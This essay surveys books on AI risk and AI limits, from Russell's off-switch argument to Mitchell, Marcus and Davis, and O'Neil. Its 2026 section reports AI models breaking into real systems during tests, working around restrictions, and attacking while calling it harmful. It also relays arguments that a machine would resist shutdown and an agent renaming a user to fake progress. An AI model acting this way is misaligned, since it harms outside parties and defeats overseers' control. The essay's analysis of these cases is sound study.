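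A machine is sometimes right to override a person. The paper's example is a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. But a machine that is certain and mistaken would treat a sensible adult the same way. Russell acknowledges that a machine can still resist being switched off if it starts with a bad prior and comes to believe that it knows people's preferences perfectly. He says only that the work has "taken a bite out of" the problem. The machine is also supposed to become more certain as it learns, so its reason to defer will shrink over time, whether or not it has learned the right thing.

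Later researchers have generalized the result without removing this weakness. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the original assumptions as unrealistic and works out what the machine will do for any belief and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are imperfectly rational, a machine will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty may not be enough. The machine in the table is only 90% confident, and it still overrides a person who is wrong a fifth of the time.

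All of these results concern a machine that already aims to do what is best for people. The game does not address how to give a machine that aim.

### Answers to the sceptics

Russell devotes a chapter to colleagues who thought the danger was not worth discussing, and he adapted it as a magazine article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He begins with arguments that he thinks barely need an answer, such as that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, and then turns to better ones.

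Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people. By Kelly's reasoning, nobody could call people smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people allow it.

Andrew Ng compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answers that when to start work depends on how long the work will take as well as how far away the danger is. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work. Russell adds that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

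Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, said that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell replies that a robot told to fetch coffee would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were off. Oren Etzioni had compared people who warned about AI to the weavers who attacked mechanical looms. Russell responds by asking whether nuclear engineers who want to control a reactor are against electricity.

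These are good answers to the claim that there is nothing to worry about. They do not show that catastrophe is likely, but Russell's argument mostly does not require them to. As Slate Star Codex observes, he defends a weaker claim than Bostrom's. He claims only that machines will eventually become more capable than people and that preparation should start early, without assuming that machines will improve themselves suddenly.

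His argument about switching machines off is weaker. He writes that we can no more switch them off than we can beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by putting stones on the right squares. Three years later, CHAI's own researchers found a simple way to beat superhuman Go programs. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) calls the strategy silly and says no human would fall for it. A machine can therefore be far better than people at something and still have a weakness that people can exploit. Russell draws a different lesson, that nobody should trust systems whose workings they cannot explain.

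### Melanie Mitchell's objection

On 31 October 2019 the *New York Times* published a reply to Russell by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whose own book on AI had come out that month. *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (Mitchell, 2019), a reprint of the essay, argues that Russell has misunderstood intelligence. Mitchell writes that people's ability to reason is hard to separate from their emotions, desires and sense of self. In her view, a generally intelligent machine would develop its objectives by living in human society, and its "common sense, values and social judgment" would keep it from doing anything like killing everyone to reduce carbon dioxide.

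Mitchell also doubts that a machine could have the flexibility of a human mind and keep the speed and precision of a computer. She cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered, "perhaps not." He was partly right, since early language models were poor at long multiplication even though they ran on chips that do billions of sums a second. But developers then let the models run calculations in ordinary software, which combined flexibility with speed and precision. Mitchell also expected generally intelligent AI to take "many decades, if not centuries," which looks much too long after the progress of 2026.

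Her main objection does not depend on dates, and she admits she cannot prove it. Russell had already answered a similar objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the trouble it was causing. Russell replies that the program might understand perfectly well, but if its objective gives no weight to the trouble, the knowledge will not change what it does.

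Russell's reply works if a machine's objective is separate from its knowledge, as it is in the standard model. Mitchell denies that the two could be separate in a generally intelligent machine. So their disagreement is partly about how engineers will build such machines, and neither of them could settle it by argument in 2019.

Russell and Mitchell debated on the Munk Debates podcast in February 2021, on the motion that the quest for true AI is "one of the great existential risks of our ..." (CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021)). Russell returned to the story of King Midas and said that nobody knew how much time was left to rebuild AI on a new foundation. According to the Computing Community Consortium, an American computing body whose council included Mitchell, she answered that seventy years of research had shown AI to be much harder than expected. She was more worried about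 surveillance, bias and untrustworthy systems.

*Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a listener's account, suggests that the two debaters used "intelligent" in different senses. Russell meant the power to achieve a wide range of goals, while Mitchell meant something that included being helpful or friendly. This difference explains much of their misunderstanding. But agreeing on a definition would not have told them whether developers could build a machine that had this power but was not friendly.

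Mitchell has kept to her view, saying in an April 2024 interview that she did not believe that a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values" (quoted in Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*). In a column summarised by the Santa Fe Institute, she also questioned Russell's remedy, arguing that machines would have to grasp humanlike concepts before they could learn ethical ones from behaviour.

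### Readers, reviewers and the Reith Lectures

Russell lists reviews, prizes and university symposia among the book's successes but gives no sales figure. About 5,100 people have rated it on Goodreads, a website where readers review books, and three quarters of them gave it four or five stars. They chose to read and rate it, so they are a poor sample of the public. CHAI announced editions in Turkish, Korean, Japanese and Ukrainian in *New Translations of Human Compatible* (2021). A British reissue with a new afterword followed in September 2023, according to CHAI's *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023). The reissue suggests that the publisher saw new demand after ChatGPT.

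Most reviewers liked the book. The *Guardian* called it the most important book on AI that year. James McConnachie of the London *Times* found it fascinating, but thought its technical parts too difficult and its philosophical parts too easy. In *Nature*, David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute, praised Russell's treatment of misuse but complained of a "dizzyingly inconsistent account of 'intelligence'", according to an extract on the review aggregator Book Marks.

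In *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, Dihal (2020) praised the book's clarity and humour but thought that too many people were writing about superintelligence and too few about unfair algorithms. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at Tegmark's institute, later examined the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They found no evidence that such talk had caused the rise in AI hype and investment, and thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. Their finding addresses only part of Dihal's complaint, which was about how researchers divide their attention.

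Dihal also retells a story from the book. At a World Economic Forum meeting, Russell said off the record that superintelligence might arrive within his children's lifetime. Less than two hours later, the *Daily Telegraph* published an article quoting him, with pictures of Terminator robots.

In 2021 the BBC gave Russell a much better chance to put his case in his own words by choosing him to deliver the Reith Lectures, its annual series of radio talks by a prominent thinker. He was the first computer scientist to give them, according to CHAI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021), and he spoke in Newcastle, Edinburgh, Manchester and London about jobs, war and human control. Radio 4 and the World Service broadcast the talks. The last aired on 22 December, according to UKRI's *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021), eleven months before the release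 of ChatGPT.

In that lecture he set out the three principles and argued for abandoning the standard model. The summary in BBC Radio 4's *AI* adds that he saw similarities to his idea in menus, market research and democracy, which are all ways of asking people what they want. Listeners therefore heard the book's remedy as well as its warning, while newspaper readers often got only the warning.

Even so, more people may have seen Russell's 2017 short film *Slaughterbots* than encountered the book or the lectures. The film is about small drones that hunt and kill people, and Russell, citing Jaan Tallinn, reports that it has had more than 75 million views. Many people may therefore know him for a warning about misuse, in which the machines do exactly what their owners intend.

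### Objectives that nobody wrote out

The typical engineer in Russell's 2019 book writes down an objective and gets it wrong. Developers of a language model instead train it to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, then use scores from people or other software to train it to give more of the answers that score well. They choose the text and the scoring method, but they don't write out in full what the finished model should aim for, and nobody can work out its aims from the billions of numbers inside it. Russell says such a system works "according to unknown principles".

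This training resembles Russell's third principle, since the model learns from what people write and which answers they prefer. It also gives Mitchell some support, because a current model ordered to reduce carbon dioxide would understand, without being told, that its users wanted to stay alive. But the training does not guarantee Russell's second principle. A model can score well without tracking how unsure it is about people's wishes, or stopping to ask when it is in doubt. The scores are also a fixed objective and can leave things out. Unlike Midas, who knew what he had wished for, developers may not know what their model has learned to pursue.

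Events in 2026 partly tested these ideas. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

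The incidents support Russell's claim that a capable system can do damage in pursuit of an ordinary task, without malice or a wish to survive. They also show why he wants machines to account for their uncertainty. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to its target being simulated, and going ahead is worth +10 if the target is simulated and −20 if it is real. Acting immediately has an expected value of +7, but asking someone who knows has an expected value of +9, because the model would then go ahead only if the target is simulated. In a further report in October, on unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic wrote that its models had mostly worked around a restriction when they should have stopped.

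The UK government's AI Security Institute found evidence that bears more directly on Mitchell's objection. After a Claude model attacked a real software project in one of the institute's tests, the institute replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although when asked separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. As Russell had warned, its knowledge of right and wrong did not reliably guide what it did. Mitchell could answer that such a model is not yet generally intelligent, but if she would say this of any system that behaves badly, no evidence could count against her view. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much their behaviour would improve outside a test.

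The incidents give less support to other parts of Russell's account. Nobody had given these models a badly worded objective like Midas's wish. People had given them false information about where they were and had connected them to the internet by mistake, so a writer who blames faulty tools could also cite the incidents as evidence. Anthropic also suspended internet access for its internal tests, which the superintelligent machine in Russell's book would have prevented.

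## Domingos, Mitchell, and Marcus and Davis (2015 to 2019): machines that understand too little

In three books published between 2015 and 2019, four researchers argued that people should worry about weak machines they trusted too much, rather than the very capable ones Bostrom and Russell feared. Pedro Domingos gave the idea its best-known wording in *The Master Algorithm* (2015). He wrote that people fear computers will become clever enough to seize control, when in fact "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world."

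The blogger iconix (2017) opened a post called *Master Algorithm* with Domingos's line, and Melanie Mitchell quoted it in the *New York Times* in 2018. Domingos repeated it to a Portuguese magazine, according to Técnico Lisboa's *Pedro Domingos is one of the authors recommended by Bill Gates*. The line also points to a problem in all three books. If machines are dangerous because they are too stupid, the obvious remedy is to make them cleverer, but Bostrom and Russell feared very clever machines.

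### Domingos and the five tribes

Domingos is a computer scientist at the University of Washington. Most of his book explains machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from examples. He sorts the field's researchers into five "tribes", each with a favourite method. The table applies the methods to an invented task, using records of mushrooms that experts have identified to judge whether a new one is poisonous.

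| Tribe | Inspiration | How the program would judge a new mushroom |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolists | Logic | It finds rules that would explain the records, such as "white gills and a ring mean poison", and applies them |
| Connectionists | The brain | It adjusts the connections in a network until the network gets the recorded mushrooms right, then runs the new one through it |
| Evolutionaries | Natural selection | It breeds rival programs, keeps and recombines those that make the fewest mistakes, and uses the winner |
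| Bayesians | Probability | It starts with a probability of poison and revises it for each feature of the mushroom |
| Analogisers | Similarity | It looks up the most similar mushroom in the records and gives the same answer |

The symbolists' method, inverse deduction, is probably the least familiar. Deduction goes from "Socrates is human" and "humans are mortal" to "Socrates is mortal". Inverse deduction starts with the two facts about Socrates and looks for the missing rule that connects them. The connectionists' method is the basis of the deep learning that Kai-Fu Lee thought would transform business.

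Domingos hoped that someone would combine the five methods into a "master algorithm" that could learn anything from data. In *How Artificial Intelligence Will Revolutionize Our Lives*, a *National Geographic* interview, he told Worrall (2015) that such an algorithm could discover Newton's law of gravity from the movements of the planets. He said it might arrive tomorrow or in hundreds of years, but he guessed it would come within our lifetime. He thought the discoverer would probably not be a professional in the field.

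Domingos wanted readers to worry about their own ignorance of machine learning, because companies and governments would otherwise decide what it was for. He told Worrall that the technology could be a dangerous tool for a surveillance state. A spy agency cannot employ enough people to read everyone's messages, but a program can scan them all and pick out the suspicious ones.

Domingos told readers to stop worrying about an AI takeover. He also thought robot soldiers could be more humane than human ones because they do not get angry or frightened, and he called a ban on them "a huge mistake". Russell made the short film *Slaughterbots* in 2017 to argue for a ban.

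Collins (2017), in *Pedro Domingos's The Master Algorithm*, thought the chapters on the tribes were excellent but found the opening and close absurdly optimistic. Domingos expected every job to improve and stock market crashes to become fewer and smaller. Collins objected that he had hardly considered what would happen when many people's algorithms, with different data and aims, interacted at high speed. If a thousand house-hunters each had a program that bid instantly for any underpriced flat, prices could become erratic even if every program worked perfectly.

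On 1 June 2016, Bill Gates recommended both *Superintelligence* and Domingos's *The Master Algorithm* at a technology conference, according to Quartz's *Bill Gates says these are the two books we should all read*. The two books disagree about what to fear, so his recommendation doesn't show which argument he accepted. China's president, Xi Jinping, also had a copy of Domingos's book on his shelves.

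### Mitchell and the barrier of meaning

Melanie Mitchell did her doctorate under Douglas Hofstadter. Her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) opens with a visit the two made to Google, where Hofstadter told a room of engineers that their work terrified him. Mitchell's dispute with Russell began the month the book came out.

A program that composed music in the style of Chopin had fooled listeners at a leading music school, and Hofstadter dreaded learning that a few shallow tricks could reproduce what he most valued in people. Human beings would then be "relics". He was not afraid that machines would kill anyone. Unlike Domingos, who feared that machines were too stupid for their work, he feared that stupid machines might do it well enough.

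Mitchell replies to her old teacher that machines have not crossed the "barrier of meaning", a phrase she took from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota. People make sense of a scene or sentence by connecting it to what they know about objects, other people and causes. A program that has learned to match patterns to labels can often give the same answer without any of this knowledge, and then fail where a person would not.

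Mitchell describes a network that one of her students trained to separate photographs with animals from photographs without them. It did well, but the student discovered that it was relying on blurred backgrounds, which are common in wildlife photographs because the photographer focuses on the animal. Other researchers had made a good network call a school bus an ostrich by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice.

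Mitchell's example for language is a story about a man who orders a rare hamburger, receives a burnt one and storms out without paying. Readers infer, without being told, that he did not eat it. Programs of the time could not reliably make such inferences. In her 2018 essay, she reported that Google Translate translated the "pen" in "I put the pig in the pen" into French as the word for a writing pen.

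Mitchell wanted readers to worry that people would give brittle systems too much independence without knowing their weaknesses, which included racial bias and vulnerability to hackers. She did not believe that superintelligence was "anywhere on the horizon". A researcher who had trained in the same period as Mitchell called her essay "spot-on regarding the hype" in a 2018 blog post that gets her name wrong, *Melanie Miller says, As someone who has worked in A.I. for decades*.

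Publishers Weekly thought Mitchell's book should calm ordinary readers' fears. The *Christian Science Monitor*'s reviewer also expected many readers to feel relieved, but was surprised that Mitchell then described her own ambition to give machines common sense. The reviewer wondered whether anyone should be trying to do that if machines' lack of common sense was what kept people safe from superintelligence.

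### Marcus and Davis test the products

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has founded two AI companies, and Ernest Davis studies commonsense reasoning at New York University. Their book *Rebooting AI*, published in September 2019, is about the distance between what people expect of AI and what it reliably does. Marcus and Davis divide this distance into three gaps (summarised in Prometheus Root's *Rebooting AI*). People see a mind where there is only a program, mistake success on an easy problem for progress on a hard one, and assume that a system that works some of the time will soon work all of the time.

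In the chapter *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?*, Marcus and Davis describe checking products themselves. One was Google's Talk to Books, which the news site Quartz had said would "answer any question by reading thousands of books". Google had turned each sentence in 100,000 books into a list of numbers that roughly encoded its meaning. The tool did the same with a user's question and returned the 20 passages whose numbers were closest to the question's.

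Marcus and Davis asked, in three wordings, about Judas, who betrayed Jesus for thirty pieces of silver. They repeated the test for the website of *Rebooting AI* (2019) just before the book's publication.

| Question | Passages naming Judas, first test | August 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver? | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Who betrayed his teacher for 30 coins? | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
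| Who sold out his teacher for 30 coins? | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

All three questions depended on the same fact, so a reader who knew the story would have answered them all. The program did worse the further the wording moved from the usual phrase.

Another test used a children's story in which a boy named Almanzo finds a wallet and asks Mr. Thompson whether he has lost one. Mr. Thompson slaps his pocket. To explain why, a reader has to know that people keep wallets in their pockets, can lose them without noticing, and can feel through the cloth whether a wallet is there. A leading program of November 2018 identified Mr. Thompson as the person who had found the wallet. When asked for a fast food restaurant that was not McDonald's, Apple's assistant Siri listed three branches of McDonald's.

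Marcus and Davis concluded that computers were "functionally illiterate" and that deep learning was "not going to solve this problem". They argued that a reader builds a mental model of the people and events in a story, while deep learning only finds correlations.

Marcus and Davis wanted to combine deep learning with classical AI, in which programmers represent facts and rules explicitly. In *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* (2019), they describe asking Google whether George Washington owned a computer. None of the first ten results gave the answer. A system with built-in knowledge of time could compare the date of Washington's death with the date of the first computer and answer no, even if nobody had ever written that down. Marcus and Davis thought machines should start with such knowledge of time, space and causality, and add to it by observing the world.

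In InfoQ's *Q&A on the Book Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis listed criminals, surveillance, bias and misplaced trust among their worries, but their largest concern was that AI's benefits would never arrive, because fear and disappointment would deter people and researchers would stay fixated on deep learning. They told readers not to worry about Bostrom's paperclip machine. In their view, a machine that understood the world well enough to be dangerous could also understand an instruction not to injure people. On its page for the book, Penguin Random House promised that if we are wise, we need not worry about "machine overlords".

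Marcus and Davis posted endorsements of their book on their website from the linguist Noam Chomsky, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the chess champion Garry Kasparov, and Oren Etzioni, who had polled AI researchers to rebut Bostrom. Domingos wrote that every technology executive should read the book. The Economist ran an extract and an interview with Marcus, and the TechTalks article *Rebooting AI* (2019) called the book "a much-needed reality check".

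Kyunghyun Cho, a deep learning specialist who helped develop modern machine translation, was harder to persuade. He wrote in *a short note on “Rebooting AI” by Marcus & Davis* that the book's arguments felt lighter than he had expected from its title and authors. He had found a colleague's recent work on common sense more convincing.

Endorsements are much better documented than sales for all three books. Some of the praise was mutual, so it is weak evidence that the argument reached people who did not already accept it. A joint review of Mitchell's book and *Rebooting AI* in JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, is better evidence of reach. The review said that AI's progress was "hitting the buffers".

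### Four limits, checked against 2026

Reading is the limit that AI has most clearly overcome. Marcus and Davis called reliable machine reading "a fairly distant prospect" and said AI could not understand legal contracts, scientific articles or doctors' notes. ChatGPT came out three years later. Today's models routinely answer questions like those about Almanzo, handle negation, and combine information from many documents.

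Deep learning did most of this, so the book's forecast about the method was wrong. Some evidence does support the combination Marcus and Davis proposed. Current models often write and run ordinary programs to calculate or look things up, and Lean, the language of the Riemann proof, is a system of explicit logic. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger added a purely rule-based program to a neural network in a contest of abstract puzzles. The combined system scored 31.5%, better than either part alone. But the contest limited computing power, and the leading models gained their abilities without programmers first building in time, space and causality.

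Common sense is harder to judge because people disagree about how to measure it. Davis had helped assemble sentences such as "Elsie tried to reach her aunt on the phone, but she didn't answer", in which a program must work out who "she" is. He and Marcus wrote that deep learning could not even begin to tackle such problems. According to Communications of the ACM, some teams in a four-year American military research programme on common sense met most of its benchmark goals in about a year, thanks largely to language models. The programme's manager, Matt Turek, said this did not mean the models had learned common sense, and Davis doubted that the field had good ways to measure it.

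Another problem with the tests, which Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) point out in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, is that their answer keys treat common sense as the same for everyone, although people vary enormously in what they believe. A model whose answers differ from the key may still agree with many people.

Driving was a favourite example of a task that requires understanding the unexpected. Marcus and Davis told InfoQ that driverless cars were "perhaps a decade or so away". Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to other American cities. Driverless cars reached those cities sooner than Marcus and Davis had forecast, though a car that can drive anywhere a person can is much harder to build.

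Of the limits these books described, uneven reliability is the one that has lasted. The AI models that broke into real companies' systems in 2026 were skilled enough to get in but misjudged whether the systems were real. Mitchell had warned about a similar combination of a system with too much independence and users who did not know its weaknesses. But the models could do this damage only because they were so capable, which a reader of the three books might not have expected.

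The 2026 tests also weaken Marcus and Davis's reassurance about paperclips. They assumed that once a machine could understand harm, people could simply tell it not to cause any. The model in the UK government institute's test could often recognise harm when asked but attacked anyway, so common sense was not enough to make it safe, though it may be necessary for safety.

### What the authors say now

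In January 2025, Davis and Marcus defended their book in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*. They conceded that newer models no longer made the specific mistakes they had found in GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, but thought that many of the problems they had raised in 2019 remained unsolved. One recent model, for example, answered as if an astronaut on the far side of the Moon could see the Earth. They wrote that developers could fix any one example, but new ones kept appearing. This is a fair criticism of patching, but a list of mistakes doesn't show how often a system makes them or whether it makes fewer than before.

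They also predicted that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, would not work well until researchers made major progress on common sense, perhaps by rethinking the whole approach. They cited a test of 175 office tasks in which the best model completed 24%. One agent could not find the colleague it needed on the company's chat system, so it renamed another user with that colleague's name. Less than two years later, agents often complete a skilled programmer's day of work, and developers achieved this without abandoning deep learning.

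Marcus still stresses that AI systems are unreliable. In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, he names Mitchell and Davis as fellow sceptics and cites a review by Caltech and Stanford researchers of reasoning failures. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) admits that AI companies' high valuations lasted much longer than he expected, but says the systems still follow instructions poorly. He adds that nobody would be surprised if AI-written code had caused that month's Microsoft outage, though Microsoft said AI was not the cause, according to the Associated Press.

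Marcus's worries have changed more than his opinion of the technology. In 2019 he worried most that AI's promise would go to waste. By October 2026, when he published *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, his list of harms included fraud, disinformation, surveillance and a wave of hacking. In between, he wrote a book about regulating the industry. He argued for outside rules again in a 2026 PBS News interview, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, prompted partly by fears that companies were losing control of their models.

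Mitchell's views have changed less. In her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, she argued that researchers keep underestimating how complicated human intelligence is. Hofstadter came to fear something worse than he had described to Google's engineers, and said in 2023 that machines might soon eclipse humanity. Domingos is still looking for his master algorithm. You On AI's *Pedro Domingos* names his recent proposal, "tensor logic", as one candidate. So far, the most general learning programs have come mainly from one tribe, the connectionists.

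### Did reassurance leave readers unprepared?

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, object to telling people that dangerous AI is too far off to worry about. Like Russell, they think a distant date is no reason to delay, and they compare waiting for clearer signs of danger to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already on fire. Their survey cites Mitchell's 2021 paper. They were unlikely to find merit in a sceptic's argument, because they set out to classify sceptics by "the type of mistaken thinking involved".

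A hospital manager choosing software in 2019 needed to know that a program trained on one hospital's scans might fail on another's, but did not need to guard against a superintelligence. Marcus and Davis wrote partly for such managers and for journalists who had been repeating companies' claims. They also told InfoQ that AI needed "appropriate regulation".

The books mixed a description of AI's weaknesses with a forecast that those weaknesses would last a long time unless researchers changed direction. The description was accurate for 2015 to 2019, and Marcus and Davis even published updates when a product improved. The forecast held up poorly. A school that took it seriously in 2019 would have had no reason to plan for computers that could write pupils' essays, which arrived three years later.

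Nobody has measured whether people who read these books prepared less than people who did not. Marcus's conduct suggests that doubt about machines' abilities need not lead to complacency. He still thought the technology was unreliable, but in March 2023 he joined Russell and Tegmark in signing the call for a pause in training, as the magazine Skeptic notes.

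## O'Neil, Buolamwini, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2016 to 2024): harm from systems already in use

Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (Crown, September 2016) is about software that most people never get to test, unlike the products Marcus and Davis could test by typing in questions. Her examples include programs that rank job applicants, price insurance or advise judges on sentences. Joy Buolamwini's *Unmasking AI* (2023) and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI Snake Oil* (2024) are also largely about software used to judge people. Both came out after ChatGPT, when Buolamwini, Narayanan and Kapoor also had to answer people who thought extinction was more urgent.

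### From test scores to dismissal

O'Neil left a university post in mathematics for the hedge fund D. E. Shaw in 2007, shortly before the financial crisis. The experience convinced her that people trust bad models because they look mathematical. In her book, a harmful model has three features. It is opaque, so the people it is used on cannot see how it works. It is used on a large scale, so one mistake can affect thousands of people. And it does damage, for example by causing people to lose a job, a loan or their freedom. A baseball team's model of its players does not count as harmful by these criteria, because the statistics are public and the team soon finds out when a prediction is wrong.

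Her opening case is Sarah Wysocki, who taught ten- and eleven-year-olds in Washington, D.C. Her headteacher and her pupils' parents thought highly of her. But the school district had introduced a system to find and dismiss weak teachers, and half of her evaluation depended on a "value-added" score, which worked roughly as follows:

1. Pupils sat a standard test each spring.
2. A consultancy's model predicted each pupil's next result from earlier results and from facts such as family poverty.
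3. The model compared the real results with the predictions and averaged the differences across the class.
4. The district combined this score with classroom observations and dismissed teachers whose totals were too low.

The district dismissed Wysocki and 205 other teachers in 2011. She suspected that the model had relied on false data. Some of her pupils had arrived with high marks from another school but could barely read, and newspapers had reported an unusual number of erasures on that school's answer sheets. Suppose a child's real level was 50, but someone corrected the answers to raise the score to 65. The model might then predict 70 for the following year. If the child reached 58 with a good teacher, the model would count a gain of 8 points as a shortfall of 12.

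Nobody proved that this had happened, and the district rejected her appeal. A school in a richer part of Virginia hired her within days. O'Neil's deeper complaint is that the district had no way to discover such a mistake, because it took a low score as proof of bad teaching and never checked whether the teachers it dismissed were bad at their jobs.

The scores were also erratic. O'Neil describes a New York teacher, Tim Clifford, who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next without changing how he taught. One class is a small sample, so a few pupils can move the average a lot. But the scores do contain information. The economist Raj Chetty and two colleagues reported in 2014 that pupils of high-scoring teachers went on to earn more as adults. A district could therefore use the scores to learn something about its teachers as a group but still badly misjudge an individual teacher.

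In 2017 a federal judge let Houston teachers' challenge to a similar system go to trial because they could not check scores that came from a secret formula. The district then agreed to stop using such scores to dismiss teachers. The judge's concern about secrecy was close to O'Neil's, though the teachers had sued in 2014, before her book came out. Her main remedy was to have independent experts audit such models, which legislators later wrote into some laws on algorithmic discrimination.

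*Weapons of Math Destruction* made the longlist for the 2016 National Book Award and won the Mathematical Association of America's Euler Book Prize in 2019. The research paper *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) cites it in its first paragraph, which discusses software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan.

### Three systems and 1,270 politicians

Buolamwini was a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when face-tracking software failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. *Unmasking AI*, which Random House published in October 2023, is partly a memoir of what she did next, including her study with Timnit Gebru, then a researcher at Microsoft.

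Buolamwini and Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels a face as male or female. About 80% of the people in one existing collection of test photographs and 86% in another had lighter skin, which limited their use, so the researchers built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin colour. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker.

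The table gives the share of each group that the software mislabelled in April and May 2017.

| System | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

IBM could have advertised its system as 88% accurate, yet it mislabelled about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women and only one of the 385 lighter-skinned men. Random guessing would have mislabelled about half the women, so a 35% error rate is very poor.

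To check whether worse photographs from the African parliaments explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were sharp and the members varied widely in skin colour. Microsoft's system made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women, but it mislabelled 23.8% of darker-skinned women. Skin colour may not be the whole cause, because Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the companies' training photographs may also have included too few examples of the facial shapes or ways of presenting as a woman that were common among these politicians.

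The study did not test whether software could identify a suspect, which is a different task from labelling someone's sex. Its introduction did warn that a confident mistake by face recognition software could lead to a false accusation. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after such software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a blurred image of a shoplifter. The police had also failed to investigate properly, so better software would have removed only one of the causes of the arrest.

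When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested newer versions of the companies' systems in 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women had already fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft and 17% at IBM. Amazon's system, which had not been in the first test, had an error rate of 31%. The first study thus had an effect years before the book came out, and many people had already seen Buolamwini and O'Neil in the 2020 documentary *Coded Bias*. Buolamwini does not think accuracy is enough, however, because a government could use an accurate system to track people more effectively.

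### Software that predicts lives

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Kapoor, his doctoral student there, begin *AI Snake Oil* (Princeton University Press, September 2024) by complaining that people use "AI" for technologies with little in common. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, produces text or pictures. Predictive AI forecasts what a person will do or become, and institutions use these forecasts to decide whom to hire, lend to or release on bail. Narayanan and Kapoor thought generative AI was useful and improving, though companies oversold it. They thought much predictive AI did not work and perhaps never would. People impressed by ChatGPT might wrongly assume that a hiring program was equally advanced.

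Even a correct prediction can lead to a bad decision. Researchers trained models on hospital records to estimate which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. In the records, these patients had died less often because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger.

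The best evidence that individual lives are hard to predict is the Fragile Families Challenge. Narayanan helped write up the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). The data came from a study that had followed children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed parents, teachers and the children, tested the children, and visited their homes. The organisers gave entrants 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, from the child's birth to age nine.

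Entrants had to predict six outcomes at age 15:

- the child's school grades
- the child's "grit", or perseverance
- whether the family had been through an eviction
- how much material hardship the family faced
- whether the main carer had lost a job
- whether the main carer had joined a training programme

The organisers released the outcomes for half the families, so that entrants could build their models, and withheld the rest. Everyone therefore worked on the same problem with the same data, and nobody could adjust a model to fit the withheld outcomes. In all, 160 teams submitted valid entries.

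The organisers scored the entries on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the squared errors were 20% smaller than from guessing the average, which makes the typical error only about 11% smaller. If guessing the average typically missed a child's grades by 0.70 points, the best model would typically miss by about 0.63.

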